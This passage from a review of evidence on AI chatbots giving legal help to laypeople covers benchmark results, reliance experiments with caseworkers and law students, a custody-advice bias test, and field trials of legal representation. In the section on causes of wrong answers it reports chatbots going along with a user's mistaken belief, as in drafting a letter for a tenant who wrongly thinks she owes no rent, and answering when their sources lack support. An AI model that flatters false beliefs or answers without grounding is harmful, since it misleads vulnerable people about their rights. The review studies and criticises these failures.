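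Failed searches explain only about 11 of the 52 points that the best version missed, because the correct provision was among the ten results for 89% of the questions. The model lost the other points by choosing the wrong provision from the list or leaving out the subsection. *LEGO* (2026) contains a similar case about a lease with no fixed term. One system found the right chapter of the civil code but picked the article on when rent is due instead of the one on how either side can end the lease.

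Law students at the University of Chicago started compiling a database of landlord and tenant law for LeaseChat, a free tool they were building to explain leases and local housing law to American renters. Their teacher, Kimball Dean Parker, told LawSites that the database did not make answers more accurate once they used GPT-5 and other reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The students dropped the database and spent their time on grading answers and improving the instructions to the model. In the University of Chicago's *Inside the Law School's AI Lab*, Parker again says that they saw no "significant accuracy gains". Neither account gives figures, so it is unclear how many answers the students graded or how large a gain they could have detected.

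This does not contradict the tests from Ontario and New South Wales. A large model has probably learned far more tenancy law than Qwen2.5-7B, and the students seem to have graded explanations, which do not require a model to remember subsection numbers. In New South Wales, four extra safeguards barely changed accuracy but removed nearly three-quarters of the serious failures. The students may have missed a similar benefit, since a renter who can open the statute behind an answer can show it to her landlord.

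### Questions as laypeople ask them

Lou and Shin object that in such tests experts have already sorted the facts. They distinguish legal reasoning, which means applying the law to a well-formed question, from lawyering, which includes getting from a client's confused story to that question. Benchmark scores therefore give only an upper bound on how well a model will serve someone without a lawyer. Lou and Shin say that access to justice depends on the lower bound, meaning how well the model does with the confused story.

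The gap between the two bounds could also widen. Lou and Shin cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), in which Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason better made them 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they could not answer. A developer who trains a model to raise its benchmark scores might therefore improve it for lawyers while making it worse for their unrepresented opponents.

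The best-known English-language legal benchmarks have this flaw. Lou and Shin write that every legal benchmark they know of has it, which is a little too sweeping. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) lists a Belgian collection of questions that people had sent to a nonprofit legal service and a Chinese collection from online forums.

Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law-school exams, and made them harder to read. In one version they put a typing error in every fourth, third or second word. In another they added 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. They also scattered such sentences through the question itself. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) generally did worse on the altered questions, and the models' ranking changed.

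Lou and Shin rightly draw no firm conclusions from this. The models are small and old. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a modest drop could be chance. The changes to the questions were also unrealistic, since few people misspell every second word or add descriptions of scenery to a legal question. Lou and Shin chose scenery as an easy case because earlier research found that models perform better when the added text is unrelated to the question. Every question still contained all the facts the models needed, so the experiment tests untidy questions but not incomplete ones, which are the more serious problem by Lou and Shin's own argument.

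Zhao and colleagues compared lay and expert questions more directly. They had a language model write questions based on the facts of real Canadian court decisions, half in the style of a layperson and half in that of a legal professional. Law students and a paralegal then wrote reference answers to the 532 questions the researchers kept. Three retrieval systems searched a library of court decisions and answered the same questions. In the table, the search score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant decisions appear near the top of the results. The other measure is the share of statements in the system's answer that the reference answer supports.

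| System | Search score, lay | Search score, expert | Supported statements, lay | Supported statements, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.505 | 0.537 | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| Gemma | 0.468 | 0.475 | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| Qwen | 0.442 | 0.508 | 43.5% | 41.4% |

In the best version of each system, expert wording always improved the search but did not always improve the answer, and the differences were small. In simpler versions, lay wording harmed the search more. Zhao and colleagues think the better versions made up for lay wording because most of them first drafted an answer and then searched again with the draft, which contained legal terms the user had not known. If so, software can do part of the translation that Lou and Shin call lawyering.

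The low percentages in the last two columns do not mean that most statements were false, because a correct statement could be missing from the reference answer, which often relied on different court decisions. Zhao and colleagues estimate that between 8% and 29% of statements were hallucinated. The lay questions were also imitations written by a language model, which is unlikely to leave out the deciding fact when it writes about a known case. This comparison, too, probably understates the difficulty of real questions.

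In one of the imitation questions, a person asked about a former partner who kept coming back into the house, even after the police had been involved. Two of the systems retrieved a decision about police officers who entered a murder suspect's trailer in 1991. Both involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but the legal issues are unrelated. A lawyer would see this at once, but a layperson might not. Even experts took more than an hour per question, on average, to check the documents that several systems had retrieved.

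### Chatbots and Georgia's school discipline rules

*We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* describes a small test by Georgia Appleseed, a nonprofit that gives families free legal help with school problems. Its staff had noticed that many parents consulted a chatbot before they called. The organisation wrote four detailed questions based on parents' conversations with its own AI tool, and put them to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions concerned a long suspension, a foster child's enrolment, special education and a disciplinary hearing.

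A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model graded the twelve replies blind to which chatbot had written them. Claude averaged 31.27 out of 40, Gemini 28.79 and ChatGPT 26.81. All three gave clear replies that were fairly accurate on federal education law. But individual raters flagged five of the twelve replies as potentially harmful, meaning that a parent who followed them might miss a deadline, give up a right or weaken her position. Three of the five came from ChatGPT. None of the chatbots consistently told parents to contact a lawyer, which Georgia Appleseed thought was the right advice in all four situations.

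Twelve replies are too few for a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample, five out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 72%. One of the three raters was a language model. Georgia Appleseed also has a competing tool and wants funding for a larger study. The pilot is more useful for showing the kinds of mistakes chatbots make when a worried parent asks for help.

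### Common causes of wrong answers

Many mistakes occur because the user has left out a fact. A mother whose son had received a ten-day suspension for fighting told ChatGPT about his behaviour, and it concluded that the school had broken federal law by not testing him for a disability. It then drafted a letter threatening legal action. A lawyer would first have asked about the signs of a disability and whether she had requested an evaluation. According to Georgia Appleseed, the signs were subtle and she had never requested one, so the school had probably done nothing wrong.

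Hu and colleagues also note that members of the public often describe their problems vaguely, and that a good test should measure whether the system notices. Some tests cannot measure this because they restrict how the system can reply. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which examines whether a person's way of writing affects the answer, includes a question from a user in Austin, Texas, about whether an employer can legally fire someone for taking medical leave. The federal right to such leave generally covers only people who have worked for at least a year for an employer with fifty or more staff. The question doesn't mention the length of employment or the number of staff, and the model cannot ask about them because it may reply only "Yes" or "No".

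A system may also answer when its sources do not contain the answer. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* by giving four models 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with ten passages to answer from. In half of the trials, they removed the passage that the model needed. The models should then have replied that the passages were insufficient, but some answered anyway. In a typical example, the question was what sentence the accused had received, and the unsupported reply was five years in prison.

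Developers can reduce this problem. In the New South Wales test, a step in which the system decided whether to answer raised the share of replies of the right kind from 69.0% to 88.7%. Franzone and colleagues trained models to recognise which of two replies the sources supported better. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law improved by 16.2 percentage points on a test about American housing statutes, so the skill seems to carry over somewhat between bodies of law.

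Another cause is agreement with the user's mistaken belief. Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord never gave me a written lease, so I don't owe him rent. How do I tell him?" In many places a spoken agreement creates a valid tenancy, and a good reply would start by correcting her. A model that just drafts the letter could get her evicted. Lou and Shin consider this the most worrying kind of failure and probably the most common, but they don't measure how often it happens with legal questions. Multiple-choice exams cannot detect it, because their questions don't come from someone with a mistaken belief.

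A chatbot's answer may be correct only in another jurisdiction. A tenant in Vancouver who does not say where she lives might receive the notice period that applies in Toronto. Zhao and colleagues began each question with the user's province, so their test does not show what happens when people forget to mention it. In the Georgia test, the chatbots usually had the parents' location but still relied mostly on federal law. They seldom explained the state's disciplinary hearings or deadlines, and one did not mention a Georgia law that set out exactly how a foster parent could enrol his child.

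The law may also have changed since the model learned it. On 1 January 2026, Czech law stopped distinguishing between sole, alternating and joint care of children after a divorce. A model that relied on older text would tell parents to choose between categories that no longer exist. Models can also cite changes that have not yet become law. One chatbot in the Georgia pilot impressed the raters by citing a new state bill on foster children, but the governor had not yet signed it. Models that can search seem to handle changes in the law about as well as legal questions in general. On *Legal Research Bench*, the average pass rate was 27.3% for questions about whether a rule was still valid or how it had changed, and 28.4% for all questions.

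### The same divorce with different names

Some legal questions have no single correct answer, but people with the same facts should still get similar replies. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gender Bias in LLMs* with a fictional Czech divorce. They asked four models how the parents should divide the care of their children. In one version the parents were called Adam and Eve, and in the other Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers added one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking or violence, to one parent's description, and ran every combination twenty times.

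Eve usually received more time with the children than Adam when each had the same problem. Across the four models, Eve received 39% of the parenting time if she had been violent towards Adam, while he received 22% if he had been violent towards her. For a parent who had repeatedly hurt the children, the figures were 19% for Eve and 3% for Adam. Intravenous drug use was an exception, with 13% for Eve and 15% for Adam.

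Much of the difference comes from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It gave a violent Eve a 68% share of the time, compared with 30% for Parent2, who had the same role in the story without the name. This may be bias or a recording error. If the model sometimes listed Adam's share first, Eve's real share would have been 32%, almost the same as Parent2's. The pattern is the same for a parent who controlled the children's social contacts, with 60% for Eve and 38% for Parent2. The researchers kept little of the replies' original text, so the cause would be hard to check.

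The other models were less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a violent Adam and a violent Eve almost alike, at 23% and 24%. GPT-5 nano gave Eve 22% and Adam 2%, but it also gave Parent1 15% and Parent2 5%, though neither name suggests a gender. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test the differences for statistical significance. But their data show that two parents who ask the same question may enter a custody dispute with quite different expectations.

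### Why a high score may not mean a better outcome

In the deposit example, a tenant who risked paying her landlord's costs needed advice that was good about 72% of the time, where "good" meant that it raised her chance of winning from 35% to 60%. In the New South Wales test, replies were trustworthy 58.7% of the time from the first, basic system and 82.3% of the time from the last, full system. These figures fall on either side of 72%, but they do not establish that she should use the full system and avoid the basic one, because Liang and colleagues did not measure anyone's chance of winning, and neither did any other test described here. A trustworthy reply might raise her chance by much less, for instance if the real dispute is about who damaged the carpet and she has no photographs.

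An accuracy score also counts every mistake equally. Two systems could both answer 84% of questions correctly, but one that makes its mistakes on the deadline for contesting an eviction would do far more harm than one that makes them on the interest due on a deposit. The score depends on the mix of questions, which researchers choose and which may not match what people ask. A system that does well on common questions could still fail most of the people whose problems are unusual.

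Finally, the effect of an answer depends on what the person would have done without it. A correct answer changes nothing for a tenant who already knew her rights. The effect also depends on whether the person follows the answer, since a wrong one does no damage if it is ignored. The mother in Georgia, for example, never sent the letter ChatGPT wrote for her. She called Georgia Appleseed, and her son was back at school the following week.

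## Experiments on how people act on AI answers

People over-rely on an AI answer when they follow a wrong suggestion they would have avoided without help, and under-rely on it when they ignore a right suggestion that would have helped. To measure either, researchers have to show people answers and record what they do. Few have done this with legal questions. The largest experiments asked the public about other people's problems, or studied trained staff who advise people with low incomes.

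### Advice from a chatbot and advice from a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), a team led from the University of Southampton, ran three online experiments with a total of 288 people. They wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a legal forum on Reddit. A lawyer and ChatGPT-4o each answered every question. In the first two experiments, participants read nine answers from the lawyer and nine from ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

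| Experiment | Participants | Average rating, chatbot | Average rating, lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who did not know the source preferred the chatbot's advice, by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. Both differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance. People who knew the source showed no clear preference, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher than the other group did. Telling people that advice came from AI did not make them less willing to act on it.

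In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Given one of each, the average participant had a 59% chance of ranking the lawyer's answer as more likely to come from a lawyer, compared with 50% for guessing. People can therefore tell the two apart, as the paper's subtitle states, but only slightly better than chance.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, which matters in two of their published examples. In one, a council had refused permission for a metal fence and told the owner to put up plain timber. The chatbot recommended complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the building is listed or in a protected area. An owner who followed the chatbot might give up a fence they were allowed to build.

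In the other example, a man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The chatbot accepted the name of the law and explained what the section prohibited. The lawyer thought the ticket must refer to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaking traffic orders for particular roads. A layperson comparing the two answers would have little reason to prefer the lawyer's.

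The comparison was a little unfair to the lawyers. There were only three, working unpaid, and they had to fit their advice into a short summary, which lawyers seldom do for clients. The chatbot's answers were shorter but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken difficult language for good advice. Participants also had nothing at stake when they said they would act on the advice, because it concerned someone else's problem. But average ratings of about 7 out of 9 suggest that they were ready to believe most of what they read, whether it came from a lawyer or the chatbot.

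### Caseworkers and a chatbot of known accuracy

Better evidence on how people handle right and wrong answers comes from research on food benefits. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (formerly food stamps) but do not decide who receives it. Many cover a dozen or more complex programmes, so they cannot be experts in all of them.

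Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A client over 60 can, but a younger client without a disability cannot. The questions were difficult because the researchers based them on mistakes that auditors find in real benefit cases. Two experts confirmed each answer.

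The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. They had generated the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. With the help of experts, they chose the most useful correct suggestion for each question and, if the models had also made mistakes, the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot at one of ten levels from 53% to 100%.

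| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Their average score | Gain over no chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27 points |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, because unaided caseworkers got only about half of the questions right. But the best chatbots raised scores by only three percentage points more than the middling ones did. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76.3%, though they could have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on the medium and hard questions. On the hard ones, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% correctly.

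To separate the effects of right and wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at the 35 questions that had both. They classed each question as easy, medium or hard by how well the unaided caseworkers had answered it.

| Difficulty | Questions | Score with a wrong suggestion | Score with no suggestion | Score with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| Medium | 11 | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
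| Hard | 20 | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |

Wrong suggestions lowered scores most on easy questions, from 75.0% to 29.7%. Gosciak and colleagues describe this as a fall of about two-thirds, although it works out to 60%. More than half of the caseworkers who would have known the answer seem to have abandoned it because a chatbot suggested a wrong one.

Caseworkers' estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. This explains why they followed many wrong suggestions from bad chatbots and rejected many right ones from good chatbots.

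Years of experience made little difference to the scores. The chatbot did not save time either, as the typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without one.

### How accurate a chatbot has to be

The scores with right and wrong suggestions also allow a rough estimate of the accuracy at which a chatbot starts to help. If p is the share of its suggestions that are right, it breaks even when

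p × (score with a right suggestion) + (1 − p) × (score with a wrong suggestion) = score with no suggestion.

For hard questions, p is only about 17%, because caseworkers knew few of the answers already and wrong chatbot answers could do little harm. It is 56% for medium questions and 81% for easy ones. A chatbot that was right 70% of the time at every level would improve answers to hard questions and make answers to easy ones worse.

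The estimate for easy questions rests on four questions, and a real chatbot probably makes fewer mistakes on those. Like an accuracy score, the calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. But the general pattern plausibly holds for legal questions too. A tenant who has no idea how to answer a court summons may gain from a mediocre system, while one who already knows her deadline could be misled by a wrong answer.

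Because the researchers set the accuracy themselves, their results should remain useful longer than a test of one chatbot would. Someone can measure a newer model's accuracy on the same questions and look up roughly how much caseworkers gained at that level. The chatbot that inspired the study scored 85%, which puts it in the middle group, where caseworkers gained 24 points. If a current model scored 97%, they might gain only a few points more, unless they also became more willing to follow it.

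However, people's trust in chatbots may have changed since 2025. If caseworkers now accept nine suggestions in ten, they will reject fewer right answers but also repeat more wrong ones. The style of the answers also matters, because a newer model might give more persuasive explanations for both right and wrong answers.

Real use is also harder than the experiment, in which caseworkers did not have to work out what to ask and chose from four or five answers. On a set of 89 questions, the chatbot that inspired the study scored 85% in multiple-choice form but 76% when answering in its own words. In the experiment, 37% of the caseworkers failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results on the grounds that caseworkers are often distracted at work, and the results were similar without them.

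### The chatbot in daily work

Nava, a company that builds technology for government programmes, developed that chatbot and tested it in Los Angeles County in 2025. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. The chatbot searched Nava-approved sources and linked to them in its answers.

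About 65% of the caseworkers used the tool, and they entered an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over the 14 weeks. It was higher at organisations where staff dealt with new clients quickly than at those where they worked with the same families for a long time. A few people used the tool heavily, mostly at sites where staff took an active part in training and colleagues encouraged one another.

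Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons for the low use. Some caseworkers checked clients' benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others preferred official websites, or worried that the rules in its answers might be out of date. The chatbot also could not list nearby shelters or hotlines, which clients often need. Some caseworkers felt they already knew the answer, so giving a client a phone number was quicker.

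That last reason is worrying because unaided caseworkers in the experiment got more than three-quarters of the hard questions wrong. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer will not open the chatbot, however accurate it is, so under-reliance may be a larger problem in daily work than in an experiment that puts a suggestion next to every question.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average. This increase is relative, comparable to the rise from 49% to 70% among all caseworkers who saw suggestions in the experiment. The estimate seems to be based on those hypothetical questions, not on the advice clients received during the pilot. Evidence that the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier was inconclusive, partly because too few of them answered the final survey. Chen and colleagues do not report whether more clients received benefits.

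The pilot also shows why a tool for caseworkers may not suit their clients. The chatbot's answers required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, which is above the recommended 8th grade but well below the college level needed for the official manuals. A caseworker can put such an answer into simpler words, but a client using the chatbot alone would not have that help.

### Answers with evidence attached

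People seem to catch more mistakes when they can quickly check an answer against a document. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this with 66 law students and real debt cases from Los Angeles. Companies that buy unpaid debts had asked the court for default judgments, and the students had to check whether the paperwork met seven legal requirements. Some students, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation for each requirement and quoted the passage or table in the case file it relied on.

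Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than students without it, and took 25.9% less time. They noticed most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted errors that students without it avoided. One requirement was that the company had sued within four years of the debtor's last payment. Unaided students judged this correctly 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. By contrast, caseworkers using the best chatbots were about 20 percentage points less accurate than the chatbots alone.

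The quotations probably helped, but the two experiments differ in other ways. The law students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes for each case. They also had the evidence and could check a payment date on the quoted page, while a caseworker could not confirm a benefit rule from the question alone. Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

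Debtors could benefit from such an assistant without using it themselves or even replying to the lawsuit. Only 6% of debt defendants in Los Angeles reply. In 18 of the students' reviews, the amounts in the company's papers did not match and the judgment should have been smaller. Students with the assistant caught 94% of these errors, compared with 61% for students without it. The effect could be larger or smaller for court staff, who have about four minutes per case.

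A tenant checking a chatbot's answer about her own dispute has a harder task than the students, because she has to find the source and judge whether it applies to her, and many people may not try. *Credible, Not Always Correct* analyses 153 Reddit posts from 2023 to early 2026 by people who had used AI for a legal matter of their own. Only 17.3% described checking the answers themselves, for example with an official source, a professional or a second model. Fifteen people had compared several models. In 30 of the discussions, the person asked other Reddit users to assess the AI's advice while they could still change course.

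These figures may understate how often people check AI answers, since someone can look up a statute without mentioning it in a post. Reddit users who write about their legal problems are also an unusual group. But the posts, unlike the experiments, involve real disputes, and they give little reason to expect that people check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

### Laypeople with a live chatbot

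Very few experiments have had laypeople work on a legal problem with a live chatbot. The closest is *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 16 people in China without legal training. The participants read one court judgment as an ordinary document and another with an AI tool that explained the reasoning and linked each explanation to the original text. With the tool, they worked faster, found the task less demanding and felt they understood the decision better, but their scores on a comprehension test did not reliably differ.

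With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but it is still a reason to distrust studies that only ask users whether a legal tool helped them. The caseworkers in Los Angeles were similarly poor judges of their chatbot's quality.

The same 16 people then read a third judgment with DeepSeek, a general chatbot. They still had to decide what to ask it, fit its answers together and check them against the judgment. Everyone used DeepSeek last and on a different case, so the study cannot show whether it was better or worse than the other two methods. Reading a judgment is also easier than deciding what to do about an ongoing dispute.

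Some researchers use a language model in place of the layperson. *LexPilot* (2026) does this to test how well legal models consult with laypeople about Chinese civil cases. To check that the simulated client behaved realistically, two legal experts wrote three questions for each of 72 cases. One asked directly for a missing fact, one asked for it in everyday language, and one only mentioned the legal topic. The client rarely revealed the fact when the question only mentioned the topic, so a system has to ask good questions to do well. This test is closer to a real consultation than an exam question is, but it cannot show whether a person would understand or follow the advice.

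Real clients are also under more strain than the people in these experiments. Before its tool was built, *JudgmentLens* surveyed 34 people who had been through legal proceedings, and 29 reported anxiety, helplessness or dissatisfaction because they had trouble understanding a judgment. A tenant facing eviction may check an answer more carefully than a paid volunteer would, or she may accept the first reassuring sentence. Because she also knows less than a caseworker with four years' experience, a right answer might help her more, but she would be less able to reject a wrong one.

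Researchers could test some of this by adapting the mock court portal experiment that Lou and Shin cite, in which retired judges graded claims without knowing whether a layperson or a lawyer had written them. If researchers randomly gave half of the laypeople a live chatbot, the judges' grades would show whether the chatbot helped people write better claims.

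## Field trials of legal help, with and without AI

Someone with a well-written claim can still lose, so researchers also need to follow real cases to the end. They have done this for much longer with human help than with AI. In a typical randomised trial, researchers arrange for some participants to be offered a lawyer and later compare all participants' official records. A chatbot can explain the law and draft papers but cannot speak at a hearing, so trials of lawyers give a rough idea of the most that advice could achieve in each kind of dispute.

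### Student lawyers and unemployment benefits

When a worker or an employer in Massachusetts disputes a decision about unemployment benefits, an administrative law judge hears the case afresh. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, which law students run under supervision, represents workers at these hearings and gets more requests than it can accept. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, used this excess demand to run a trial between 2008 and 2010. The Bureau offered a student lawyer to 78 of 207 eligible callers, selected at random, and gave the other 129 callers the phone numbers of other legal services.

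About 76% of the people with an offer won, compared with 72% of those without one. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. After adjusting for the claimants' backgrounds, Greiner and Pattanayak estimated that the effect of an offer was between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 9. A small benefit is therefore quite possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The offer did slow cases down. The average time from first interview to decision was 53 days with an offer and 37 days without, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The students interviewed witnesses and tried to get the employer's file, which may account for some of the extra time. The delay mattered because about a third of the Bureau's clients had wrongly been refused benefits and would eventually have won, and the offer probably made them wait longer for their first payment. Greiner and Pattanayak conclude that, in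 purely financial terms, the Bureau's clients might have been better off without the offer.

They do not blame the students, whose work they consider very good. One possible explanation is that people who find the Bureau's number and call it are unusually capable of handling their own case. The hearings may also be easy for people without lawyers, since the judge asks many of the questions a lawyer would ask, or the issues may be simple. If any of these explanations is right, a chatbot would have little room to improve the result either.

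The trial measured the effect of an offer, which differs from the effect of having a lawyer. Some people decline an offer, and some who don't get one find a lawyer elsewhere. If an offer matters only because it leads people to use the help, then

effect of the offer = effect of using the help × (share who use it when offered − share who use it anyway).

Suppose a lawyer raises a person's chance of winning by 20 points, and 90% of people offered a lawyer end up with one, compared with 40% of people who aren't offered one. The offer then raises the average chance of winning by only 10 points. The same dilution affects any trial of a chatbot, because many people will ignore the one they are offered and others will use ChatGPT on their own.

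Earlier studies that compared people with and without lawyers suggested that representation made a large difference in unemployment hearings. Greiner and Pattanayak distrust nearly all such comparisons because lawyers tend to choose strong cases, and people who look for a lawyer may be more determined or better organised than those who don't. Among dozens of studies of representation in civil cases, Greiner and Pattanayak found only two credible, and both had assigned lawyers at random. A comparison of people who consult a chatbot with people who don't would have the same weakness as the earlier studies.

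### Lawyers in eviction cases

Lawyers made a much larger difference in a field trial of eviction cases in a Massachusetts district court. According to Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those not offered it. The tenants without an offer could still get "unbundled" help, in which a lawyer does one part of the work, such as explaining the court forms, and leaves the rest to the client.

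The same researchers ran a second trial, with 184 cases, in a Massachusetts housing court. According to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, it compared full representation with limited help from a "lawyer for the day", who assists tenants at the courthouse when their case comes up. This time the researchers found no significant difference.

| Trial | Offered to some people by chance | Available to the others | Result with the offer | Result without it |
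|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment hearings | Student lawyer | Phone numbers of other services | 76% won | 72% won |
| Evictions, district court | Lawyer for the whole case | Limited help, such as with forms | About two-thirds kept their homes | About one-third kept their homes |
| Evictions, housing court | Lawyer for the whole case | Lawyer for the day | No significant difference | No significant difference |

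The two eviction trials differed in their legal aid offices as well as their courts. *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, compares how each office found its clients, which cases it screened out, and how its lawyers conducted a case. An office that searches for tenants with good defences and fights hard for them should change more results than one that takes whoever arrives. The comparison group also matters. Tenants in the housing court already had some of what full representation offers, because a lawyer for the day can negotiate with the landlord's lawyer in person.

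Two trials in two courts cannot separate these causes, but they make it risky to expect the same benefit from a chatbot everywhere. In the unemployment hearings, most people who were not offered help won anyway. In the district court, most tenants without a lawyer lost their homes, even though they had access to help with understanding and filling in forms, the kind a chatbot can most easily imitate. Neither eviction trial had a group with no help, so this limited help may have saved some homes, but the district court tenants who relied on it did much worse than those with a lawyer.

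### Self-help guides and letters

Before chatbots existed, leaflets, guides and standard forms were the closest thing to them that legal services offered. In *Thinking Like a Non-Lawyer*, Greiner, Jiménez and Lupica (2023) say these materials are also the main help that Americans with low and moderate incomes get when they look for legal assistance. The three law professors distinguish access to legal knowledge from "deployment", the ability to use it.

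*Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers*, by Greiner, Jimenez and Lupica, describes a tenant who came to court with photographs of serious problems in her apartment and knew the law was on her side. When she negotiated with the other side in the hallway, she neither showed the photographs nor mentioned her legal defences. When asked why, she said, "It didn't come up." A chatbot could not have told her anything useful about the law that she did not already know. It might have helped her more by rehearsing the negotiation with her or telling her to begin by showing the photographs.

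Greiner and his colleagues suspect that fear, shame and hopelessness stop people who are sued over debts in the same way. They designed a trial to test whether better self-help materials would make a difference. The kit covered how to defend a collection lawsuit, correct a credit report and negotiate with creditors, according to Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Dalie Jimenez and Others Developing Self-Help Kits for Consumers with Debt Problems*. Connecticut Legal Services agreed to carry out the project. AEA RCT Registry's *Financial Distress Research Project* lists the intervention dates as July 2016 to June 2022. The main outcomes include whether the debtor wins the lawsuit, by how much, and what happens to the debtor's credit score.

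Those are good outcomes to measure, because a kit could make people feel better informed without helping them win anything. But the registry entry describes a hypothesis, so it is not evidence that the kits work.

*Plain Language Debt Collection Letter Packet Enhances Defendant Knowledge, Engagement* describes a plain-language letter packet that Texas Appleseed, a nonprofit, wrote for courts to send to people sued by creditors. In Texas, 62% of judgments in such cases between 2017 and 2021 were default judgments. Texas Appleseed studied the packet and concluded that defendants who received it would understand their case significantly better and be more likely to respond.

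Responding to a lawsuit does not mean winning it, and Texas Appleseed was testing its own work. But a response usually prevents a default judgment, and a letter from the court reaches people who would never consult a chatbot. The case for written information is therefore strongest at the start of a lawsuit, when one clear instruction may be enough, and weaker during negotiations in the courthouse hallway.

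### AI tools for legal aid staff

Software can also help people who never use it, if it lets legal aid staff take on more clients. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and gave 91 people up to two months of free access to paid AI tools. The tools were GPT-4, an AI legal assistant called CoCounsel, and Gavel, which turns templates into forms that are filled in automatically. At the end, 90% of the participants reported being more productive, and 75% intended to keep using AI.

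Everyone in this trial had the AI tools, and only the additional "concierge" support was assigned at random. This support included office hours, personal assistance and examples from colleagues. According to Law360, 88% of people with this support reported positive effects, compared with 62% of those without it. The trial is therefore decent evidence that support makes staff happier with AI tools. It cannot show how much they would have got done without the tools, because there was no comparison group without them.

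The 90% also includes very small improvements. Only a quarter of the participants reported a medium or high increase in productivity, according to Law360. Participants judged their own productivity, which people can get badly wrong. *Before we bet big on AI, we need evidence it drives impact* (Arundel, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive, although they had taken 19% longer. That trial tested older coding tools and is weak evidence about today's, but it is a good reason to measure time rather than ask participants to estimate it.

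An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025) describes an experiment that measured legal work done with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal tool called Vincent AI, and without AI. Both tools raised productivity in five of six legal tasks, by about 34% to 140%, and improved the quality of the work, though the work done with o1-preview also contained some hallucinations. These gains suggest that Chien and Kim's participants were probably right that AI saved them time. Models have improved a great deal since, so staff today may save more.

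The time saved may not go to additional clients. Bréyon Austin, who took part in the study, manages volunteers at a free drop-in legal clinic in San Francisco. In Legal Talk Network's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* (2024), Austin explains that volunteers have about an hour with each client and could spend 20 minutes or more of it looking up local rules. AI returned results almost immediately, although the volunteers still had to check them. They used the time saved to talk with the client for longer.

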